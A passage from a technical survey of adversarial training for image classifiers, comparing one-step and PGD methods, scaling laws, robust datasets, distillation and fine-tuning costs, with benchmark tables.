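| N-FGSM | 78.59 / 47.77 | 53.22 / 24.86 | 47.50 / 18.79 |
| NuAT | 80.98 / 50.10 | 52.63 / 14.41 | 26.63 / 10.20 |

Only LIET on Tiny-ImageNet has higher robust accuracy than PGD training, by 0.11 points. The standard deviation between seeds is 0.09 for LIET and 0.16 for PGD training, so this is a tie. LIET also loses seven points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 and three on Tiny-ImageNet. FGSM-PGI matches PGD training more closely overall. Its accuracy is within 0.6 points of PGD training's under attack on all three datasets and within 2.7 points on clean images.

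NuAT is the best one-step method in the benchmark on CIFAR-10, but it fails on the harder datasets. The cause seems to be its penalty weight, at least on CIFAR-100. When Teymourian and colleagues lowered the weight from 4 to 1 for datasets with more classes, NuAT reached 22.13% on CIFAR-100, close to their PGD result of 22.88%. On Tiny-ImageNet the lower weight didn't help, and NuAT reached only 10.32%.

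An average over seeds can hide a failed run. ELLE, which penalises departures from local linearity, scored 32.46% on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. Two seeds near 47% and one near 3% would produce those numbers. The same calculation for 50-step PGD puts the bad seed at about 37%, so even a fairly long PGD attack would have missed most of the failure. The ranking of the top methods also depends on the attack. LIET leads averaged PGD training by 1.8 points under 50-step PGD but trails it by half a point under AutoAttack.

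Pan and Yao have a stake in the results, since they also co-wrote LIET and FGSM-UAP. However, their code is public, and N-FGSM trails PGD training by 2.7 points in their benchmark, which is close to the gaps in independent tests by Teymourian and colleagues (2.2 points) and by You and Lee (3.2 points).

Pan's reset method later did better under the same protocol, reaching 50.45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, 27.15% on CIFAR-100 and 20.47% on Tiny-ImageNet. It ties with averaged PGD training on CIFAR-10 and beats it by 0.25 and 0.70 points on the other two. A run takes 1.05 hours, compared with about two for PGD training. The resets had no effect on CIFAR-100 or in the reported Tiny-ImageNet runs, so the gains there come from two penalties on the difference between the model's scores for clean and attacked images. Pan tuned the penalty weights separately for each dataset, and he compares the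 candidates in his tables by AutoAttack accuracy, so the chosen weights may be partly fitted to the test images.

The PGD baseline had no such penalties. PGD training gained 1.58 points when it used You and Lee's loss, which is more than Pan's lead on either dataset. One-step training with a better loss can therefore match PGD training with a plain loss, but whether it can match PGD training with an equally good loss is still an open question.

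### Larger budgets

One-step training gets riskier as the budget grows, because the loss has more room to bend within a single step. Teymourian and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 at four budgets and measured accuracy under ten-step PGD:

| Method | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 66.44% | 48.73% | 37.54% | 29.23% |
| SORA | 66.86% | 48.64% | 37.32% | 27.12% |
| ATAS | 61.53% | 41.91% | 12.08% | 8.86% |

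ATAS adapts its step to the size of each image's gradient, and its accuracy varied by almost ten percentage points between runs at a perturbation limit of 12/255. MultiGrad changes only the pixels whose gradients have the same sign across several random starts. Its accuracy fell from 36.65% at 12/255 to 0.00% at 16/255.

The remaining accuracy figures are probably too high. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, one network trained by Zhao and colleagues had 36.82% accuracy under ten-step PGD but only 15.72% under AutoAttack. In the same experiments, FGSM-RS, FGSM-MEP and gradient alignment all had 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack. The best result was 22.47%, from FGSM-MEP with the penalty on outlying weights. Zhao and colleagues list no PGD-trained network alongside it, so we can't tell how much robustness one-step training loses at this budget.

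### Choosing a method

For a new dataset, a reasonable procedure is:

1. Work out what PGD training would take. For a small network on CIFAR-10 it is about two hours on one graphics processor, and the best one-step methods save some 75 minutes. Someone who needs a single network of this size should use PGD training with weight averaging.
2. If many runs or a larger network make that too slow, start with FGSM-PGI, or with N-FGSM if memory is short. Try SORA if both collapse. At budgets well above 8/255, treat every one-step method as doubtful.
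3. Keep a running average of the weights. It takes almost no computation and gives the trainer something to return to.
4. After every epoch, run ten-step PGD on about 1,000 held-out images. If accuracy falls sharply below its best, go back to the averaged weights or an earlier checkpoint.
5. Count the tuning runs. On the benchmark's timings, a fourth run of N-FGSM or a third of LIET uses up everything saved against one PGD run.
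6. Test the final network with AutoAttack, and report every seed as well as the mean.
7. Compare it with PGD training that has the same averaging, schedule and extra loss terms, on a smaller version of the task if necessary.

The check in step 4 is necessary even for a method that has never failed, because Pan points out that four runs without a collapse are statistically compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%.

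## Robust training on large datasets, and reusing its results

One-step methods nearly match PGD training when both use a small network and CIFAR-10's 50,000 original images, with each reaching about 50% accuracy under AutoAttack. The most robust networks now exceed 73%, and most of the difference comes from their size and from hundreds of millions of generated training images. A faster attack reduces the compute needed to train such a network but doesn't supply the images. People without enough compute can still reuse robust networks that others have trained, though some ways of doing so preserve much less robustness than they appeared to in early tests.

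### The accuracy to match in 2026

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a 94-layer network with 93.68% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Judging by the sizes they list for similar networks, it has about 365 million parameters.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a higher score, 75.28%, for the most robust CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench. That network has the same architecture plus MeanSparse, an operation added after training. MeanSparse removes small deviations of a feature from its average, so it can mask gradients much as rounding does. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists a MeanSparse network at 44.78% under AutoAttack but 42.25% under an attack with BPDA, which is below the 42.66% for the same network without MeanSparse. The CIFAR-10 score may be inflated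 in the same way, so 73.71% is the safer target. The best CIFAR-100 network without MeanSparse used 50 million generated images.

For ImageNet at 4/255, a reasonable minimum is the 56.12% of the PGD-trained Swin Transformer in the tests of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues. That is well above the average for the ImageNet networks on RobustBench. Bunzel also compared each robust network's clean accuracy with that of a similar network after ordinary training:

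| Dataset and budget | Robust networks | Mean clean accuracy | Mean under AutoAttack | Mean clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 points |

About half of these comparisons use a related architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 shrinks to 13.96 points. That is still large enough that a method that needs less compute could be useful by losing less clean accuracy, even if it only matched adversarial training on robustness.

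There is also less computation to save on ImageNet. The four robust ImageNet networks used in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), including two large ones from the top of the RobustBench ranking, were all trained using PGD with three steps. Each update therefore takes four passes. With a one-step attack it would take two, so the switch can at most halve the computation.

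### What a record run costs

Bartoldson and colleagues count forward passes, which gives a finer estimate than counting forward and backward passes together. An ordinary update costs about three forward passes, because the backward pass takes twice as much work as the forward pass. An attack step costs only two, since it needs the gradient for the pixels but not for the parameters. Their update therefore adds up as follows:

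- Ten attack steps cost 20 forward passes.
- The attack also needs the network's output on the clean image, which costs one more.
- The TRADES loss compares the outputs on the clean and attacked images, which takes two forward passes and a backward pass through both, or six in all.

The total is 27, nine times the computation of an ordinary update. By the same count, the total for plain PGD training is 23 with ten steps, 9 with three and 5 with one. Replacing ten steps with one reduces computation by a factor of 4.6, rather than the 5.5 given by the simpler count.

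For a whole run with N parameters and D training images, they find that

$$\text{floating-point operations}\approx 7822\,N D$$

fits all their WideResNets to within 1%. With N = 365 million and D = 500 million, this gives about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations. Training a 53-million-parameter network for the equivalent of 100 epochs on the original dataset would take about 2 × 10¹⁸, some 700 times less.

The formula leaves out the compute needed to generate the images. The record run used 300 million images from three diffusion models, which took 18 to 20 steps per image. At one network pass per step, that is nearly 6 billion forward passes, compared with 13.5 billion for the robust training itself. The networks differ in size, so the counts aren't directly comparable, but a compute estimate for robust training should include image generation unless someone else has already generated the images.

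### How far more computation can go

To find out how best to spend a given amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained more than 200 combinations of network and dataset. They varied the quality of the generated images too, measuring it by FID, a score that is lower when generated images resemble real ones more closely. They then fitted the loss under attack with the formula

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

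The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks with more images. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited network size and data. B and E also depend on image quality.

With good images, the best network size grows as computation to the power 0.48, and the best number of images grows as computation to the power 0.52. With 100 times the computation, the network should therefore be about 9 times as large and the number of images about 11 times as large. With the worst images, a simpler fit gives exponents of 0.73 and 0.27, so most of the extra computation should go into the network.

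Bartoldson and colleagues used these rules to train a network with 79 million parameters that reached 71.59% under AutoAttack. An earlier record network had 267 million parameters and reached 70.69%. The smaller network was trained on more images with the same amount of computation, and it takes less than a third of the computation to run. Shrinking a network to half the size that is best for training would increase the training computation by only about 10%, which is worthwhile for anyone who has to classify many images.

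The formula also predicts that accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or 700 million times the record run. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the experiments, which used about 10²² operations in total, so the exact number is unreliable, but it suggests that larger runs of the same kind won't solve the problem.

Some of the remaining error may come from the attacked images rather than the network. The record network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack, and Bartoldson and colleagues asked three members of their own team to classify the attacked versions. Their average accuracy was about 64%. Assuming people would classify all the other images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%. The researchers judged 727 attacked images invalid because the original object was unrecognisable or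 seemed to have been replaced by another. Excluding those images raises the network's accuracy to 79.49%.

The close match between the two estimates of 90% is weaker support than it looks. The study had three participants, who also made mistakes on the clean versions of these small pictures. The 90% also measures how they handled images designed to fool a network, not images designed to fool people. Still, evaluators should be suspicious of a method that scores above 90% on this test.

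### Why robust classifiers need more data

Schmidt and colleagues showed that robust learning can need more examples than ordinary learning, by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of pixels. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, construct a problem in which the number of examples needed grows exponentially.

Each example has d numbers. The first d − 1 are +1 or −1 at random, and a fixed table assigns a label, also +1 or −1, to each of their 2^(d−1) combinations. The last number is the label multiplied by a tiny amount δ. An ordinary classifier can read the label from the sign of the last number and is always right. An attacker can set that number to 0 with a change of size δ, so a robust classifier has to know the table. A perfect robust classifier exists, because small changes can't flip the signs of the other numbers. But if the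 table is random, learning some of its entries reveals nothing about the rest. With n training examples, average robust accuracy is therefore at most

$$\frac12+\frac{n}{2^d}$$

For a training set the size of CIFAR-10, n is 50,000. With d = 23, the table has about 4.2 million entries, and the examples cover at most 1.2% of them. No learning algorithm can then average more than 50.6% robust accuracy, however long it trains, compared with 50% for guessing.

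Prach and Lampert tested whether the real images in CIFAR-10 have anything like the tiny last number in the random tables. They split the images into principal components, which are directions in pixel space ordered by how much the images vary along them. They trained an ordinary network and a Lipschitz network on images that kept only some of the components. The Lipschitz network's accuracy is certified for l2 changes up to 36/255.

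| Components kept | Share of variance | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |
| All 3,072 | 100% | 94% | 62% |

Components 513 to 3,072 contain only 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network trained on them alone reached 85% accuracy. In the third row, they raise ordinary accuracy from 43% to 86% but certified accuracy only from 31% to 35%. A robust classifier cannot use most of this information, so it must learn more from the rest.

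Prach and Lampert then varied the amount of training data but kept the computation the same, so when they halved the dataset, they doubled the number of epochs. On CIFAR-10, every doubling of the data added about 5 points of certified accuracy. On CIFAR-100, accuracy hardly rose at first because the smallest datasets were too small for the network to learn much. On MNIST, it levelled off once it was already high. Training for longer on the same images helped much less, and the gains shrank as training continued.

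Lipschitz networks have enough capacity to fit the CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly within the certified radius when trained long enough, but they did much worse on the test images. Generated images help, with diminishing returns unless the network grows too. A million images is more than four doublings of CIFAR-10. If each doubling added 5 points, certified accuracy would rise from 62% to about 83%. The best network that Prach and Lampert cite used a million generated images plus the originals and reached 78.1%.

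### What this means for cheaper attacks

On a fixed dataset, a faster attack can save time, but using that time for more epochs soon stops helping. The saved time is more useful if the trainer can put it into new images and a larger network. By the scaling formula, 4.6 times the computation allows about twice as many images and a network twice as large. At the current record level, that may add two points or less, since Bartoldson and colleagues needed a network 4.6 times as large to go from 71.59% to 73.71%. They used ten attack steps throughout, so their results don't show whether one-step training would stay stable in runs this long.

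Another way to save computation is to train on smaller images first. A 112 × 112 image has a quarter as many pixels as a 224 × 224 image, so a convolutional network needs about a quarter of the computation to process it. If 90% of training uses the small size and the rest uses the full size, the total is 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 = 32.5% of the computation for training entirely at full size. Masking has a similar effect in a transformer that divides the image into patches, where hiding half of the patches removes about half of the computation or more. These savings apply to both attack steps and training steps, so they add to whatever a one-step attack saves.

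An l-infinity attack becomes more powerful as the number of pixels grows, so a network that resists changes of 4/255 on small images may not resist them on large ones. The last epochs and the final AutoAttack test therefore need full-size images. Using smaller or masked images saves computation but doesn't reduce the number of different images that robust training needs.

### Training sets made from a robust network

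If the difficulty lies partly in the data, it might be possible to fix the data once and then train on it normally. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tried this. They treat any function f that turns an image into a number as a feature. With labels y = ±1 and f averaging 0, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is also robust if this remains true after an attack:

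$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\ y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0$$

They wanted a training set in which only robust features predict the label. They built it as follows.

1. Train a network on CIFAR-10 with seven-step PGD at an l2 budget of 0.5. Let g(x) be the signals that enter its last layer.
2. For each training image x with label y, pick another training image at random.
3. Change the pixels of the random image in 1,000 gradient steps until its signals are close to g(x).
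4. Store the result with the label y.

The starting image is chosen at random, so it is unrelated to the label. Any feature that the robust network does not use keeps roughly its value from that image and therefore no longer predicts the label. A second version started from random noise and took 10,000 steps.

They then trained new networks on the rebuilt images without any attacks, and tested them on ordinary CIFAR-10 images:

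| Training | Images | Clean | l2, 0.25 | l2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | original | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| PGD | original | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary | rebuilt from the robust network, random image as start | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary | rebuilt from the robust network, noise as start | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
| Ordinary | rebuilt from an ordinary network, random image as start | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

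The control in the last row suggests that the robustness comes from the robust network's features rather than from the rebuilding. But even by these figures, the new networks are less than half as accurate as the robust network at a budget of 0.5.

Building the dataset also takes a lot of computation. Rebuilding 50,000 images in 1,000 steps each takes 50 million passes, as many as 125 epochs of seven-step PGD training. It requires an existing robust network, and anyone who has that network could use it directly.

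Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, optimise the training images directly. They rely on a kernel machine whose kernel describes how an extremely wide neural network behaves after training. For training images X with labels Y, its prediction has a formula:

$$f(x)=K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\,Y$$

The formula gives the trained model without any training, so Tsilivis and colleagues can calculate how each pixel of each training image affects the final robust loss. In each round, they attack a separate batch of images with PGD, then adjust X and Y to reduce the loss on the attacked images.

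On MNIST at ε = 0.3, a kernel machine trained on the original images had 98.46% clean accuracy but 0.07% under attack. When it was trained on 40,000 optimised images, it had 97.67% clean accuracy and 42.94% under attack. A convolutional kernel trained on only 5,000 optimised images was more robust, with 96.31% clean accuracy and 76.62% under attack.

Most of this robustness is illusory. Tsilivis and colleagues found that both kernel machines and neural networks trained on the optimised images had vanishing gradients and failed under gradient-free and adaptive attacks. This gradient masking is striking because the training data alone caused it, and the models contain no rounding, randomness or other unusual parts.

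They then tested networks trained on the images of Ilyas and colleagues and found the same problem once the perturbation was large enough. The original evaluation was careful for its time, using up to 2,500 PGD steps and a second loss function, but both of its attacks followed gradients. The figures Ilyas and colleagues reported are therefore upper bounds on robustness, and probably loose ones at the larger perturbation budget. So far, neither kind of dataset is a substitute for robust training.

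### Copying and combining robust networks

Distillation transfers what one network has learnt to another, usually smaller, network. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's class probabilities instead of the plain labels. If the student copies a robust teacher only on clean images, nothing controls how its output changes nearby. Robust distillation therefore normally keeps an attack on the student, with an objective such as

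$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(x)\ \|\ p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

where KL measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. The inner maximisation is still there. The savings come from the student's smaller size, or from needing fewer epochs because the teacher's probabilities carry more information than a label.

RobustBench gives only a rough indication of what distillation adds. Low Temperature Distillation, a form of adversarial training from 2021, scores 30.59% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100. Other networks with the same architecture score between 24.57% and 32.52%, and half of them do better than Low Temperature Distillation.

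Combining existing networks takes even less work. MixedNUTS, a method from 2024, mixes the outputs of a robust network and an accurate one without further training. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy is 83.08% on clean images and 41.80% under the strongest known attack, compared with 75.22% and 42.66% for the leading single network. The user has to run both networks on every image. A combination like this also needs to be tested with an adaptive attack before its robustness score can be trusted, and RobustBench's figure for MixedNUTS does come from such an attack.

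### Fine-tuning for new tasks

A robust network can also serve as the starting point for a new task. The simplest way is to replace its last layer and train only the new one on the new classes, keeping the other layers frozen. The new layer is linear, so robustness carries over if attacks on the new images barely change the frozen features and those features separate the new classes well. Fine-tuning all the layers without adversarial examples does nothing to keep the features stable under attack.

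Fitting a network too closely to one set of labels during adversarial fine-tuning can limit how widely it can be reused. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026) studies tokenizers, networks that turn an image into a short list of codes for other models to use. Adversarial fine-tuning with labels on a small subset of ImageNet gave the best clean and robust accuracy on that subset. But when the researchers plugged the resulting tokenizer into a multimodal model (one that handles both images and text), its clean performance on other tasks dropped severely. Adversarially fine-tuning the encoder without labels improved robustness on other datasets too.

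Robust image encoders can also make the larger models that use them more robust. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a model with an ordinary image encoder scored 0 under one attack at 8/255, while models with six different robust encoders scored between 13 and 38. The robustness is partial and varies widely with the encoder.

Some recent methods change very little of the original network. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) adds a few trainable inputs to DINOv2, a family of pretrained image transformers. The training loss levels off within 200 updates on batches of eight images, each with a 30-step attack. That takes about 50,000 image gradients, or 4% of the number in one ordinary epoch on ImageNet. But the loss may level off so soon because a handful of inputs can't learn much, so accuracy under AutoAttack matters more here than how little compute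 training takes.

The evidence on ordinary image classification is limited. RobustBench lists a 2019 CIFAR-100 network that was pretrained on other data and scores 28.42%. It lists no network with the same architecture trained without extra data, so the gain from pretraining is hard to isolate.

### Spreading the cost over several tasks

An example shows when reuse saves computation. Suppose someone trains a robust network on ImageNet's 1.28 million images for 100 epochs, using three-step PGD at four passes per update. This costs 512 million passes. Each new task has 50,000 images, and the trainer has several options:

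- PGD training from scratch, with ten steps and 100 epochs, costs 50,000 × 100 × 11 = 55 million passes per task.
- One-step training from scratch costs 10 million.
- Ten epochs of ten-step fine-tuning from the robust network cost 5.5 million.
- Training only a new last layer needs one forward pass per image, or about 0.02 million full passes, plus a negligible amount for the layer itself.

If every option uses the same network and image size, the totals in millions of passes are:

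| Approach | 1 task | 10 tasks | 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training from scratch | 55 | 550 | 5,500 |
| One-step training from scratch | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Train a robust network once, then fine-tune | 518 | 567 | 1,062 |
| Train a robust network once, then replace the last layer | 512 | 512 | 514 |
| Download a robust network, then fine-tune | 5.5 | 55 | 550 |

Training the source network saves computation from the 11th task if the alternative is PGD training from scratch, but only from the 114th if one-step training is good enough. Downloading an already trained network saves computation from the first task, and people already do this. Three of the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet networks on RobustBench in February 2025 reused the trained weights of two others, according to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*.

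The table compares computation for the same number of tasks, not for the same accuracy. A new last layer on frozen features may be less accurate than a network trained for the task. But a network trained from scratch is trained on only 50,000 images, while the reused network has already been trained on 1.28 million. If the features suit the new task, reusing them reduces the data needed as well as the computation, whereas a faster attack reduces only the computation.

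None of these methods avoids min-max training. Ilyas and colleagues needed a PGD-trained network to rebuild their images, and Tsilivis and colleagues ran PGD in every round of optimising theirs. Robust distillation and fine-tuning both start from a network already trained against attacks, and usually involve training against more attacks. The user also inherits the original threat model. A network trained for l-infinity changes of 4/255 may offer little protection against a larger budget or a different norm, in which case someone has to repeat the robust training.
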